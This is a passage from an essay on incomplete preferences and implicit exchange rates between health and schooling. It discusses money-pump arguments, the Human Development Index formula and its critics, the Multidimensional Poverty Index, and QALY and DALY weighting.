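Choosing any maximal option may be safe for a single choice but leave the chooser worse off after a series of them. Suppose the ministry is about to fund H+. Someone proposes E instead, and the ministry agrees, since H+ is not better than E. Someone then proposes replacing E with H, and the ministry agrees again, since E is not better than H. The ministry now has H and has given up ten life-years for nothing.

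Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a scheme like this non-forcing. The ministry's ranking permits each swap but does not require it, whereas someone with cyclic preferences would want to make every swap. The ministry might stop at E, so a swindler could not rely on the scheme. Gustafsson still thinks the ministry has a problem, because giving up ten life-years for nothing is irrational, and a series of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices or the ranking behind them is irrational.

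One reply is that the ministry should refuse the first swap, which follows from a principle of precaution that Gustafsson defends. Roughly, you should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and cannot leave you with anything better. The principle is strict, because it forbids moving from H+ to E even if the ministry is certain that it would then stay with E.

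It also exposes the ministry to a more elaborate scheme. Suppose officials will propose up to four replacements for H+, one at a time, and the first that the ministry accepts is final. The proposals are H, then a clinic programme with 990 life-years, then E, then a smaller school programme with 2,450 school-years. The ministry knows the list in advance and reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth proposal, it could not rank H+ against the smaller school programme, so it might end up with either.
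2. At the third, it would therefore accept E. Waiting might leave it with the smaller school programme, and could not leave it with anything better than E.
3. At the second, it would in effect be choosing between 990 life-years and E. It cannot rank these, so it might end up with either.
4. At the first, it would therefore accept H. Waiting might leave it with 990 life-years, and could not leave it with anything better than H.

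The ministry ends up with H, although it could have kept H+ by refusing every proposal. Its reasoning requires it to accept this loss at the first step, and Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. But the argument depends on the principle of precaution. A ministry that rejects the principle can refuse all four proposals without choosing a worse programme over a better one.

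Another reply is to refuse the second swap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that agents should never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. A ministry that has given up H+ for E must then refuse to swap E for H. This does not require it to act against its own ranking, since it does not think H better than E. Thornley shows that the rule never requires agents to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know what they will be offered and they plan ahead. Thornley is arguing against a common claim in AI safety that, according to certain theorems, advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility or else follow strategies that leave them worse off. The money pump for incomplete preferences does not establish this, because an agent can avoid it by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything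 worse.

The cost of Thornley's rule is that the right choice depends on the past. Imagine one ministry that gave up H+ for E and can now switch to H. Another gave up an improved school programme for H and can now switch to E. To avoid a loss, the first must choose E and the second must choose H, although they face the same two programmes. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses a pair of cases like this to show that three attractive principles conflict:

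- It is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end in a needlessly bad outcome than to make a series that will not.
- One series of choices can be less rational than another only if some choice within it is less rational.
- How rational a choice is depends only on the options still available.

The essay gives up the first principle and concludes that people can money-pump themselves without being any less rational. That conclusion is hard to accept in the ministry's case, because the ministry knowingly ends up with 1,000 life-years when it could have had 1,010.

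Advocates of resolute choice say the ministry should choose a plan at the start, such as moving to E and stopping there, and carry it out. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of this advice and rejects them all. A ministry that must change its ranking to keep to the plan has in effect admitted that the original ranking was faulty. It could bind itself by signing a contract for the schools, but the original problem did not include that option, and the contract might cost more than it saved. In the mildest version, the ministry keeps to its plan unless it comes to prefer something else. This protects it from the money pump and is close to Thornley's rule. Gustafsson objects that once H+ is no longer available, its loss is a sunk cost, so taking H is not irrational.

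Gustafsson asks whether incomplete preferences are irrational, while Thornley asks whether a capable agent that has them will lose out. Gustafsson accepts that the ministry may keep to its plan, and denies only that rationality requires it to. So a ministry that just wants to avoid losing life-years can adopt Thornley's rule as a matter of policy.

A simpler policy, suggested by John Wentworth, is to switch only to something better. This also blocks the original money pump. But suppose the ministry starts with H and can get H+ only by first moving to E. Under Wentworth's rule it refuses E and never gets the extra ten life-years, as Thornley points out in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, therefore looks for a rule under which an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain.

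Critics suspect that an agent that follows such a rule will behave more and more as if its preferences were complete, because each choice restricts what it may choose later. Petersen replies that if the agent can foresee what it might be offered, repeated choices do not shrink the set of permissible options. If it cannot, they shrink the set only to a limited extent.

### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

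Another objection is that the ministry cannot avoid having an exchange rate. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that economists have often defended completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". On this view, a ministry that funds E, giving up 1,000 life-years for 2,500 school-years, must think a school-year is worth at least 0.4 life-years, even if it says the two goods share no common measure. If it refuses to name a rate, the argument goes, it will either be unable to decide or contradict itself.

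A single choice of E does not show that r exceeds 0.4. A ministry with a rate of 0.5 would choose E, but so might one with a rate of exactly 0.4 that tossed a coin, or one with no rate that picked one of two maximal options. We can infer only that the ministry does not think H better. Leonard Savage saw how hard it is to tell indifference from a gap in someone's preferences, and built his theory on the relation "is not preferred to".

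A ministry with a rate of exactly 0.4 would always choose H+ over E. If a ministry chooses E over H+ in one district and H over E in another, no constant rate fits both choices, because the first requires a rate of at least 0.404 and the second a rate of at most 0.4.

This is the inconsistency that the argument warns of, and it can do real harm. Across the two districts, the ministry has bought 2,500 school-years and 1,000 life-years. If it had made the opposite choice in each, it would have bought 2,500 school-years and 1,010 life-years. Each choice was maximal on its own, but together they wasted ten life-years. (The waste is less clear if the right rate differs between the two districts.)

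So the argument has some force against a ministry that makes many separate choices and never compares them. Such a ministry can avoid the waste by considering the choices together or by applying one rate to all of them. Using either 0.3 or 0.5 throughout would have prevented the waste, so the ministry does not need to know the true value of r, or even believe that r has one. If it can fund programmes in part, any set of choices that avoids such waste will fit at least one constant rate. Often it will fit a range of rates, and an observer still cannot tell which one the ministry holds. The ministry can avoid paralysis by choosing any maximal option.

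### Two boxes and a coin

Gaps in a ranking cause a different problem when the outcome is uncertain. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced a puzzle that philosophers call opaque sweetening. In a version for the ministry, an official seals the plans for H and E in two boxes, tossing a fair coin to decide which plan goes in which box. The official then adds enough money to the left box to fund ten extra life-years. The minister must choose a box without looking inside.

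| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | H and ten life-years (the same as H+) | E and ten life-years |
| Right box | E | H |

The left box seems better, because each box is equally likely to contain either programme and only the left box has the bonus. But if the coin landed heads, the left box contains H+ and the right box contains E, and the minister cannot rank those. If it landed tails, the left box contains E with the bonus and the right box contains H, and the minister cannot rank those either, because ten life-years are too few to settle the comparison between E and H. The minister therefore seems to have a reason to take the left box, despite knowing that it does not contain the better programme.

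Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, identify two rules that conflict here. Under stochastic dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as great a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a greater chance. The minister should therefore prefer the left box. Under statewise maximality, you need not prefer one gamble to another if you know that, whatever happens, you will not prefer what it gives you to what the other would have given you. The minister may therefore have no preference between the boxes.

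The usual argument for statewise maximality is that it is reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of yourself. If the minister could see inside the boxes, they would not prefer the left one, so they need not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference cannot be right in general. Suppose both boxes contain H, and the coin determines which of them gets the ten extra life-years. A minister who could see inside would prefer the box with the extra years, but one who cannot should be indifferent, because each box is equally likely to have them. Defenders of statewise maximality must therefore explain why we may defer to our informed selves about not preferring something, but not about failing to be indifferent.

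Miriam Schoenfield offers a different argument. The purpose of choosing well under risk, she says, is to get outcomes we prefer, and since the left box will not give the minister a preferred outcome, the minister need not prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the minister has reasons to care about health and about schooling even when those reasons do not add up to an overall verdict. On heads, the left box gives 1,010 more life-years than the right box and 2,500 fewer school-years. On tails, it gives 990 fewer life-years and 2,500 more school-years. The differences in schooling cancel out, which leaves the left box ahead by ten life-years on average.

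They also have a direct argument for taking the left box. Consider four gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | E | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | E | H |
| 3 | E | Nothing | H |
| 4 | E | H | Nothing |

Each gamble is the previous one with a programme and "nothing" swapped between two states. Either programme is clearly better than nothing, so no hard comparison arises, and the minister should not care which of two equally likely states brings the programme. By transitivity, the minister should be indifferent between gamble 1 and gamble 4. Those two gambles give the same result in state 3, so the sure-thing principle lets us ignore that state. Each gamble then gives an even chance of H or E, with the states reversed. The minister should therefore be indifferent between the two boxes before the official adds the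 bonus, and should prefer the left box afterwards.

A defender of statewise maximality could reject transitivity or the sure-thing principle. Francis and Gustafsson admit that transitivity may be less compelling once we allow gaps in the ranking, but they still find it more compelling than statewise maximality. This seems right in the ministry's case. At each permissible rate, the left box has an expected value ten life-years higher than the right box, so an official who adopted any of those rates would take the left box.

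People who accept gaps still face problems. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody treats Hare's puzzle as part of an impossibility result, which is that no decision theory for people with such gaps can meet a handful of plausible requirements. Other philosophers have focused on negative dominance, a weaker rule than statewise maximality. Under this rule, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Taking the left box does not break the rule, because the left box might contain H+, which is better than the H that the right box might contain.

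The split programme does cause difficulty. A coin toss between H and E looks better than the split programme, because it gives an average of 500 life-years and 1,250 school-years rather than 450 and 1,125. But neither H nor E is better than the split programme, so anyone who accepts negative dominance must deny that the toss is better. Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance because of a similar example about pay and holidays. Lederman, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Lederman keeps negative dominance and proposes to look for a theory without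 independence.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses this difficulty to argue against incomparability itself. Its example concerns two people's lives, but it also works for two districts. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which district gets H and which gets E. Under the second, both districts get H+ on heads and both get E on tails. Each district has a better prospect under the second plan, because its even chance of H becomes an even chance of H+. If a plan that gives everyone a better prospect is better, the second plan is better. Yet no outcome of the second plan is better than any outcome of the first. For example, H+ in both districts is not better than H in one and E in the other, because that comparison again depends on r.

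This conflict would not arise if the two programmes were comparable in the usual way. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that their principles are open to challenge, and think that someone who believes in incomparability would do best to give up negative dominance. The ministry has good reason to give it up too, because otherwise it may have to treat a plan as no better than the alternative even though the plan offers every district a better prospect.

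### Deliberating, picking and committing

The minister could deliberate further about a hard choice. Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which is the considered conclusion that neither option is at least as good as the other. Further study makes sense only if the incompleteness is tentative and the harm from delay does not outweigh the benefit of the study.

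Before the ministry pays for a pilot, it should ask whether any likely result would move the threshold between H and E out of the range of permissible rates. That range runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the threshold is now 0.4. If a pilot showed that the schools would add only 1,600 school-years, the threshold would rise to 0.625 and the clinics would be better at every permissible rate. If it showed 2,200, the threshold would be about 0.45 and the choice would be as hard as before.

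If deliberation doesn't settle the matter, the minister can simply pick. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in 1977. We choose an option when we prefer it, but when we are indifferent or our preferences have a gap, we can only pick. Tossing a coin is one way to pick, and it can also be fair. In an example from Mark Machina that Gustafsson discusses, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to just giving the treat to one of them. Patients and pupils might find it easier to accept a lottery than a decision the minister can give no reason for. But picking an option gives the ministry no reason to stay with it. If the ministry picks again whenever someone proposes a change, it is open to the money pump, so it also needs a rule like Thornley's.

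Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can do more than pick one arbitrarily. They can commit to one, and the commitment creates a new reason for choosing it. Someone who commits to the clarinet then has more reason to become a musician than a lawyer, although neither career has changed. A commitment creates such a reason only when the person's other reasons don't settle the choice, so it cannot make a worse option the right one.

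A minister who commits to the schools and one who picks them look the same on the day of the decision, but they differ when someone later proposes H. Only the minister who committed has a reason to refuse, and so avoids the money pump without a separate rule. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies here too, since he holds that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it. To answer him, Chang has to say that commitment involves more than adopting a plan. That is plausible for a career, which can become part of who someone is, but less so for a budget, because a minister's act of will does not obviously give the patients who lose their clinics any reason to accept the result.

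## How the Human Development Index trades health against schooling

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has combined health, schooling and income into one number per country, the Human Development Index (HDI). The formula sets an exchange rate between the three, whether or not anyone chose it. A minister who cannot rank clinics against schools can still pick one, but the UNDP has less freedom because it publishes a ranking of countries.

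The index starts from four statistics. Life expectancy at birth stands for health. Education has two measures: expected years of schooling, which is how long a child starting school now can expect to stay, and mean years of schooling, which is how much school adults aged 25 and over have had. Gross national income per person, in dollars adjusted for differences in prices, stands for the standard of living. UNDP turns each statistic into an index between 0 and 1 by choosing a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts:

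index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the case of Benin, using figures for 2023.

| Statistic | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean schooling (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
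| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

For income, UNDP takes the natural logarithm of all three numbers before applying the formula, on the grounds that an extra dollar does less for people the richer they are. Benin's income index is therefore (ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), or 0.550. The education index is the ordinary average of the two schooling indices, 0.396. The HDI is the geometric mean of health, education and income, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

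HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

The goalposts rest partly on fact and partly on judgement. UNDP sets the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. The maximum for expected years of schooling is 18, which is enough for a master's degree in most countries. Income is capped at $75,000 a head so that countries cannot rise in the ranking by getting richer beyond that level, which nine countries had passed by 2023.

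### The exchange rate inside the formula

A geometric mean stays the same when one of its components rises by some small percentage and another falls by the same percentage. This is all we need to find the exchange rate. One more year of mean schooling adds 1/15 to the mean schooling index and so 1/30 to the education index. As a proportion of the education index, that is 1 / (30 × education index). One year less of life expectancy lowers the health index by a proportion of 1 / (life expectancy − 20). For the two changes to cancel out, a year of mean schooling must offset

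(life expectancy − 20) / (30 × education index)

years of life expectancy. In Benin this is 40.8 / 11.9, or about 3.4. (The rate holds for small changes. Over a whole extra year of schooling it drifts, and the loss of life that cancels it out is nearer 3.2 years.)

Germany has a life expectancy of 81.4 years and an education index of 0.957, according to the country table in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components*. At those values, an extra year of mean schooling offsets a loss of 2.1 years of life expectancy in the HDI. Across the countries in the table, this figure ranges from about 1.9 years in the Marshall Islands to about 5.4 in Mali.

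The rates differ because a gain in a country's weaker dimension raises the geometric mean more than an equal gain in its stronger one. Benin's health index is about 1.6 times its education index, so a small gain in its education index raises the HDI about 1.6 times as much as an equal gain in its health index. Germany's two indices are almost equal, so the same gain in either has almost the same effect.

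UNDP gives the three dimensions equal weights, so a 1 per cent rise in any of the three indices counts the same. But the number of years of life needed to raise the health index by 1 per cent depends on the minimum life expectancy UNDP chose. If it had set the minimum at 30 instead of 20, Benin's rate would be 2.6 instead of 3.4. The maximum makes no difference to the rate, because raising it from 85 to 90 would shrink every health index in the same proportion.

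The rate can be compared with the ministry's r if we apply it to a whole generation. If everyone born in Benin had one more year of school and 3.4 fewer years of life, the country's index score would stay the same. An r of 3.4 is far above the range of 0.2 to 0.6 that the ministry's reasonable judges allowed, and it would make the school programme worth about 8,600 life-years, compared with 1,000 for the clinics.

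But the ministry could not use next year's index to choose, because life expectancy at birth responds at once to a fall in deaths, while mean years of schooling would not change until the pupils turned 25. Their extra years of schooling would then be averaged over every adult in the country. The index also counts healthy and unhealthy years of life equally.

### Costa Rica and Kazakhstan

Costa Rica and Kazakhstan are hard to rank because each is ahead on two measures, whereas in most pairs of countries in the table, one is ahead on nearly everything. Costa Ricans live more than six years longer, and their children can expect more schooling. Kazakhstan's adults have had more schooling, and its average income is about a third higher.

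| | Costa Rica | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 80.8 | 74.4 |
| Expected schooling (years) | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Mean schooling (years) | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Income per person | $23,417 | $30,989 |
| Published HDI (2023) | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| HDI with a health weight of 0.4 | 0.841 | 0.836 |

Kazakhstan ranks 60th and Costa Rica joint 62nd. To change the weights, we raise each index to the power of its weight and multiply the results. With weights of 0.4 for health and 0.3 each for education and income, Costa Rica moves ahead. The order changes when the weight on health reaches about 0.36, which is close to the one third it has under equal weighting. The last row uses the table's rounded figures, which with equal weights give 0.832 for Costa Rica and 0.836 for Kazakhstan, slightly below the published scores.

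Someone who thinks that any health weight between 0.3 and 0.4 is reasonable should therefore say that neither country had higher human development in 2023. The two were not equal either, because even if life expectancy in Costa Rica had been slightly longer, different weights in that range would still have ranked the countries differently. This is the same pattern as with the ministry's four permissible rates, but the league table cannot show it.

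In the 2026 edition, which covers 2025, the pair is easier to rank. Kazakhstan has risen to 51st with a score of 0.863, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan leads Central Asia in Human Development Index*, while Exame's *Os países mais e menos desenvolvidos do mundo em 2026* (2026) puts Costa Rica 66th with 0.838. If Costa Rica's life expectancy is still about 80.8 years, Kazakhstan now leads even with a health weight of 0.4. Costa Rica comes first only when that weight reaches about 0.48, which means caring much more about health than about schooling or income. Kazakhstan's expected schooling has risen from 14.0 years to 16.1 and its income from $30,989 to $36,084, though revised data may explain part of such a large increase in schooling over two years.

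### What a year of life costs

Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three indices. Critics objected that this made the dimensions perfect substitutes, so a country could make up for any shortfall in health with enough schooling, at a constant rate. With today's goalposts, an arithmetic mean would make a year of mean schooling worth 2.2 years of life in every country.

UNDP's switch to the geometric mean answered that objection but raised another. The economist Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. His 2011 paper, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put the figure at $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, so the index would have risen there if a policy raised average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year. The figure was $5.51 in Liberia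 and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

The index's price for a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, though average income was only 460 times higher. The switch of formula had lowered this price in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion adds in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that most users would probably not notice how far the weight on longevity had fallen in poor countries. By contrast, the index valued an extra year of school at many times what that year adds to earnings.

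The Zimbabwean figure comes from the combination of a logarithm and a geometric mean. Under the present formula, the price of a year of life is

income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe's income was $176 and the minimum was $163. The logarithm of 176/163 is only 0.08, so the income index was very low, and almost any rise in income increased it by a large proportion. The price was therefore close to zero.

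No country is that close to the minimum income now. UNDP has since lowered the minimum to $100, and Zimbabwe's income in the 2025 table is $3,511, so the price of a year of life there is about $290. Among countries below the $75,000 income ceiling, the price ranges from about $35 in South Sudan to about $8,200 in the United States. The highest is about 230 times the lowest, a far smaller gap than the one Ravallion found. Above the ceiling, extra income adds nothing to the index, so no amount of it would make up for a lost year of life. The index still puts a high price on schooling. In Benin, a year of mean schooling is worth about $1,170 a head, or 31 per cent of average income, compared with $340 for a year of life.

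Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied that these prices rest on a misreading of the index. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he argues that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to lead lives they value, and not a utility function or a measure of social welfare. Income contributes a lot to capabilities where people lack food and shelter, and almost nothing where they are rich. The enormous ratio between Qatar and Zimbabwe therefore reflects how little income adds to capabilities in Qatar, not what a year of life is worth in either country.

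Rodríguez also defends the principle behind the geometric mean with the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic. Improving health should matter more to such a country than it did before, but the old formula would not give it more weight.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agrees that perfect substitution was a dubious feature of the old index. But he argues that Rodríguez cannot consistently object to it while denying that the index's trade-offs matter, because the degree of substitution is a fact about those trade-offs. He also argues that diminishing returns to income only partly explain the trade-offs, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries.

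Ravallion's argument is stronger. Calling the HDI an index of capabilities changes what the 51 cents means, but it doesn't make the number easier to believe. The figure would then imply that Zimbabweans would have had wider opportunities with 52 cents more a year and lives one year shorter. But Rodríguez is right that nobody should quote it as UNDP's view of what a Zimbabwean life is worth, because it reflects how a formula behaved near the edge of its range.

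### Arithmetic or geometric?

*Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand 2018) makes a different criticism, about index points rather than dollars. Under the arithmetic mean, with the present goalposts, an extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.0051 to the index in every country. Under the geometric mean, the gain depends on the country's schooling and income, so the extra year adds about 0.0042 in Benin and 0.0052 in Germany. Anand thinks this violates the "universality of life claims", the ethical principle that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it.

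Anand also objects to how the geometric mean behaves when a score is near zero. Suppose a country scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on education and 0 on income. Its arithmetic mean is 0.3 and its geometric mean is 0. If its health score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.4 but the geometric mean is still 0. Zimbabwe in 2010 was nearly such a case. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that, with schooling and income unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next country in the table, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

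A further objection is that the geometric mean is less practical, because it does not split neatly into parts as an arithmetic mean does. A government therefore cannot see what share of its score, or of a change in it, came from health. Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

UNDP justified the change in 2010 by writing that the geometric mean was "more respectful of the intrinsic differences in the dimensions", since health, education and income are hard to compare. Anand finds it unclear what this means. If UNDP meant that the geometric mean avoids an exact comparison, it was mistaken, because both formulas set an exact exchange rate between the dimensions for every country. The only difference is that the rate is the same for all countries under the arithmetic mean and varies by country under the geometric mean.

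Fleurbaey (2018) defends the new formula against Anand in *On Human Development Indicators*, a UNDP discussion paper, by separating the question of how good a life is for the person who lives it from the question of whose gains should have priority. You would rather live an extra year with Italian income and education than with Zimbabwean, so an extra year of life adds more to well-being in Italy. It doesn't follow that saving lives in Italy matters more, because a just world would give priority to people who are worse off.

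Adding up the logarithms of the national indices would give a measure of the state of the world that puts extra weight on countries with low scores. On this measure, an extra year of life expectancy in Benin adds about one and a half times as much to the total as an extra year in Germany, although it raises Benin's own index by less than the extra year in Germany raises Germany's. Fleurbaey notes that UNDP publishes the list of national scores without any such weighting, so readers may take the list for a statement of priorities. He suggests that the reports discuss how to combine high and low scores while favouring the worse off.

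This answers Anand but doesn't solve Ravallion's problem, because priorities between countries don't affect the rate at which the index trades life for money within a country. A Zimbabwean government guided by the index in 2010 would still have given up a year of life for 52 cents, however much priority the rest of the world gave to Zimbabwe.

Fleurbaey also shows that the arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, that sets how easily one dimension can make up for another. The arithmetic mean has an infinite σ, and the geometric mean has a σ of 1. For any σ, a year of mean schooling offsets 2.17 × (health index / education index)^(1/σ) years of life.

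| σ | Benin | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (arithmetic mean) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The choice of σ matters a great deal in Benin but hardly at all in Germany, where the indices are in balance. Fleurbaey favours a σ of 1 or less, since a long life is of little use below subsistence and a high income is of little use to someone who dies young. With σ that low, a zero on any dimension has to mean a catastrophe that makes the other dimensions irrelevant. He doubts that having no formal schooling is such a catastrophe, because people who cannot read may still lead rich lives, and nearly everyone learns something at home. He proposes adding a constant to the years of schooling. Adding three years to both schooling measures and their maximums would lower Benin's rate from 3.4 to about 2.3. A decision about how to count learning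 at home could therefore undo most of the effect of choosing the geometric mean.

Ravallion proposed using an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then takes an arithmetic mean, so a low income no longer reduces the value of a year of life. Rodríguez complains that Ravallion, in his version, drops the special treatment of income without giving an ethical reason. Anand likes that the index splits into parts but dislikes its diminishing returns to life expectancy, which make an extra year count for less in countries where people already live long.

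Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Zambrano traces each fault to a particular axiom and shows how to build an index that has neither fault. Testing an index in only one way is risky because a formula may fit people's intuitions about which countries are doing well but not their intuitions about what a year of life is worth, or the reverse.

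### Counting deprivations instead

UNDP and the University of Oxford also publish a Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), whose exchange rates are less obvious. It counts the answers to yes-or-no questions about households, based on ten indicators. The two for health are whether anyone is undernourished and whether a child has died in the past five years. The two for education are whether nobody has completed six years of school and whether a school-age child is out of school. The other six cover electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and possessions.

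Health, education and living standards each have a weight of one third, so each health or education indicator counts for 1/6 and each living-standards indicator for 1/18. A household is poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least 1/3. The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average deprivation score. In UNDP's worked example, 80 per cent of people are poor and their average score is 56.3 per cent, which gives an MPI of 0.450.

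Counting deprivations requires weights, just as averaging does. In the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), a child's death has the same weight as a child's absence from school, or as having no electricity, an earth floor and a wood stove combined. A household deprived in five of the six living-standards items and nothing else scores 5/18, which is below the one-third cutoff, so the index does not classify it as poor.

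The weights also affect who counts as poor. A household with both education deprivations and no others scores exactly 1/3, the cutoff, so it counts as poor. If we raise the weight on health to 0.4 and lower the other two to 0.3 each, as in the comparison of Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, the same household scores 0.3 and no longer counts as poor.

In October 2026, the index recorded its first rise in the number of poor people since it began in 2010. WAM's *Rise in poverty is 'a wake-up call for the world'* (2026) gives the total as 1.2 billion people in 108 countries, 51.5 million more than in the previous update. Only 13 of those countries had new survey data. In the other 95, revised population estimates alone added nearly 16 million people to the count. The rest of the rise came from the 13 countries with new data and reflects some real change in poverty, but also population growth and differences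 in which indicators the surveys covered.

### The 2026 report and its 0.001

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. This was the slowest growth in any year since 1990, excluding the pandemic. If growth does not pick up, the world will reach 0.800, the threshold for "very high" human development, around 2060 instead of around 2030. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* adds that every developing region is below its pre-2020 path.

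A rise of 0.001 in the index is small. In 2023, world life expectancy was 73.4 years, mean schooling was 8.8 years, average income was $20,327 and the index was 0.756. Starting from those figures, the index would rise by 0.001 if life expectancy rose by two and a half months, if the average adult had one more month of schooling, or if income rose by 2 per cent, with everything else unchanged in each case.

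Readers cannot tell from the total which of these happened, and gains and losses can cancel out. If life expectancy had risen by nearly five months and expected schooling had fallen by one month, the index would also have risen by about 0.001. Something like this may have happened, since The Week's *Human development is falling decades behind* reports that expected schooling fell in a third of the world's countries. Whether a year in which lives get longer and schooling gets shorter counts as progress depends on the exchange rate between the two, and someone using a different rate could see a decline in the same data.

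UNDP rounds the index to three decimal places, which is coarse for measuring a change of 0.001, so the projection to 2060 is imprecise too. From 0.756, the world would take 44 years to reach the threshold at 0.001 a year, but only 29 years at 0.0015.

UNDP calculates the world index by averaging life expectancy, schooling and income across the relevant populations and then applying the formula once, rather than by averaging the countries' scores. An extra year of life expectancy for a million people therefore adds the same to the world index whether they live in Zimbabwe or Italy. Anand wanted this equality, which the national indices lack. But an extra dollar also counts the same wherever someone earns it, because UNDP takes the logarithm after averaging. The world index gives no priority to the worse off, so it isn't the global assessment that Fleurbaey asked for.

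Averages also hide inequality within countries. UNDP publishes a separate version of the index that adjusts for this inequality, which lowered Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437 in the 2025 edition. The main index can rise by 0.001 while the poorest people in the world gain much more than that or become worse off.

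## Where exchange rates between goods come from

In the Human Development Index, a year of schooling in Benin is worth 3.4 years of life. This rate is a by-product of the index's formula and is not based on asking people in Benin how they value the two. Health economists, safety regulators and charity evaluators instead calculate rates by asking people to compare goods or by observing what people give up to get them.

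### Weighing illness in years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. To find the weight of a year with an illness, researchers ask people what they would give up for full health. In the time trade-off, someone compares ten years in moderate pain with a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good as the ten painful ones, a year in moderate pain has a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. In the standard gamble, the alternative to ten painful years is a treatment that either gives ten healthy years or kills at once. Someone who is indifferent between the two when the risk of death is 20 per cent also gives moderate pain a weight of 0.8.

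The time trade-off assumes that people value every year of their lives equally. Someone who cares less about the distant future will more readily give up years at the end of life, which makes the illness look worse than it is. The standard gamble assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Someone who dreads any chance of immediate death will accept only a tiny risk, which makes the illness look milder than it is. Consistent with both biases, standard gambles usually produce higher weights than time trade-offs.

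Britain's best-known set of weights came from time trade-off interviews with 3,395 people in 1993. A year with moderate pain and moderate anxiety scores 0.725, so curing four people of that combination for a year gains 1.1 QALYs. The worst state on the questionnaire scores −0.594, which means people thought it worse than being dead. The original formula allowed individual answers as low as −39, so a few people with strong feelings could have outweighed everyone else. The researchers rescaled the negative answers so that none fell below −1. A newer British survey, described in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research, found fewer states worse than death, but its interviewers used a different procedure for such states.

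The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures healthy life lost, so its scale runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Its weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, in which people read descriptions of two patients and say which one is healthier. If 55 per cent choose the first patient, the two conditions are probably close in severity, and if 80 per cent do, they are further apart. Under the usual statistical model, in which people's judgements vary around a shared average in a bell curve, the second gap is nearly seven times as wide as the first. To fix the ends of the scale, researchers also ask how many lifelong illnesses a programme would have to prevent to match preventing 1,000 deaths. Severe diarrhoea has a weight of 0.24, and moderate dementia 0.37.

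This method estimates how far apart two health states are from how much respondents disagree about which is healthier. Respondents judge only who is healthier, so anyone who uses DALYs to allocate a budget must also assume that equal losses of health matter equally.

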